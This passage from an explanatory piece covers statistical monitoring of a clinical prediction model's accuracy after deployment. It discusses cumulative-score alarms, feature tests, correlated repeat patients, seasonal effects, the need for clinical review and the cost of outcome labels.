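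Instead of using windows, the clinic can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each error multiplies the score by 0.20/0.15 = 1.33, each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.80/0.85 = 0.94, and the score resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With an alarm at 20, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 240 cases after accuracy falls to 80%, or three and a half months including the wait for results. False alarms occur about once in 2,300 cases if accuracy is exactly 85%, and almost never if it is 90%. I expect statisticians would prefer this method, though a rule such as "73 errors in four months" is easier to explain to ward staff.

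The plan should include tests on the features, since they give a result a month before the outcomes do, but a positive result should be treated as a reason to investigate. Testing a handful of columns is enough, with a correction for multiple tests. The clinic should also write down in advance who receives an alarm and what happens next. Schabacker urges hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who has the authority to take it offline.

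### Repeat patients, seasons and the price of labels

The plan's calculations assume independent cases. If 400 cases come from 200 patients seen twice each, and errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the four-month test's false-alarm rate at 85% accuracy rises from 4.3% to about 8%. Dependence also affects the bet. It is fair only if the chance of an error stays at or below the assumed rate regardless of earlier results, but an error on a patient makes another likely at that patient's next visit. Counting each patient once per window solves this but discards some data.

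Seasonal changes are harder to handle. If respiratory infections lower the model's accuracy to 84% every winter, the four-month test will raise an alarm in about one winter in eight without any lasting change. Comparing each winter with the previous one avoids such alarms but shrinks the reference to a few hundred cases. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet handle dependence over time.

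A test on accuracy also cannot replace clinical review. A model that makes ten fewer false alarms but misses ten more diagnoses is as accurate as before and far more dangerous. Clinicians have to decide which errors matter, and the emergency-visit column at the two hospitals shows that someone also has to look into the records to find a cause. Hospitals need to check the human review too. In Schabacker's example, a clinician glances at an X-ray that software has already interpreted, and the hospital doesn't learn how often reviewers catch serious mistakes.

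Collecting outcomes may also cost money. If the laboratory test is not part of routine care and the clinic can afford only 40 a month, collecting 342 cases takes almost nine months. Dolin and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but warn that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. They also suggest choosing which patients to test, for example those about whom the model is least certain. The error rate among these patients, like the rate among patients picked by model disagreement, will be too high to compare with the validation error rate, so the clinic needs a random sample for the alarm, or a method that corrects for how it chose the patients.
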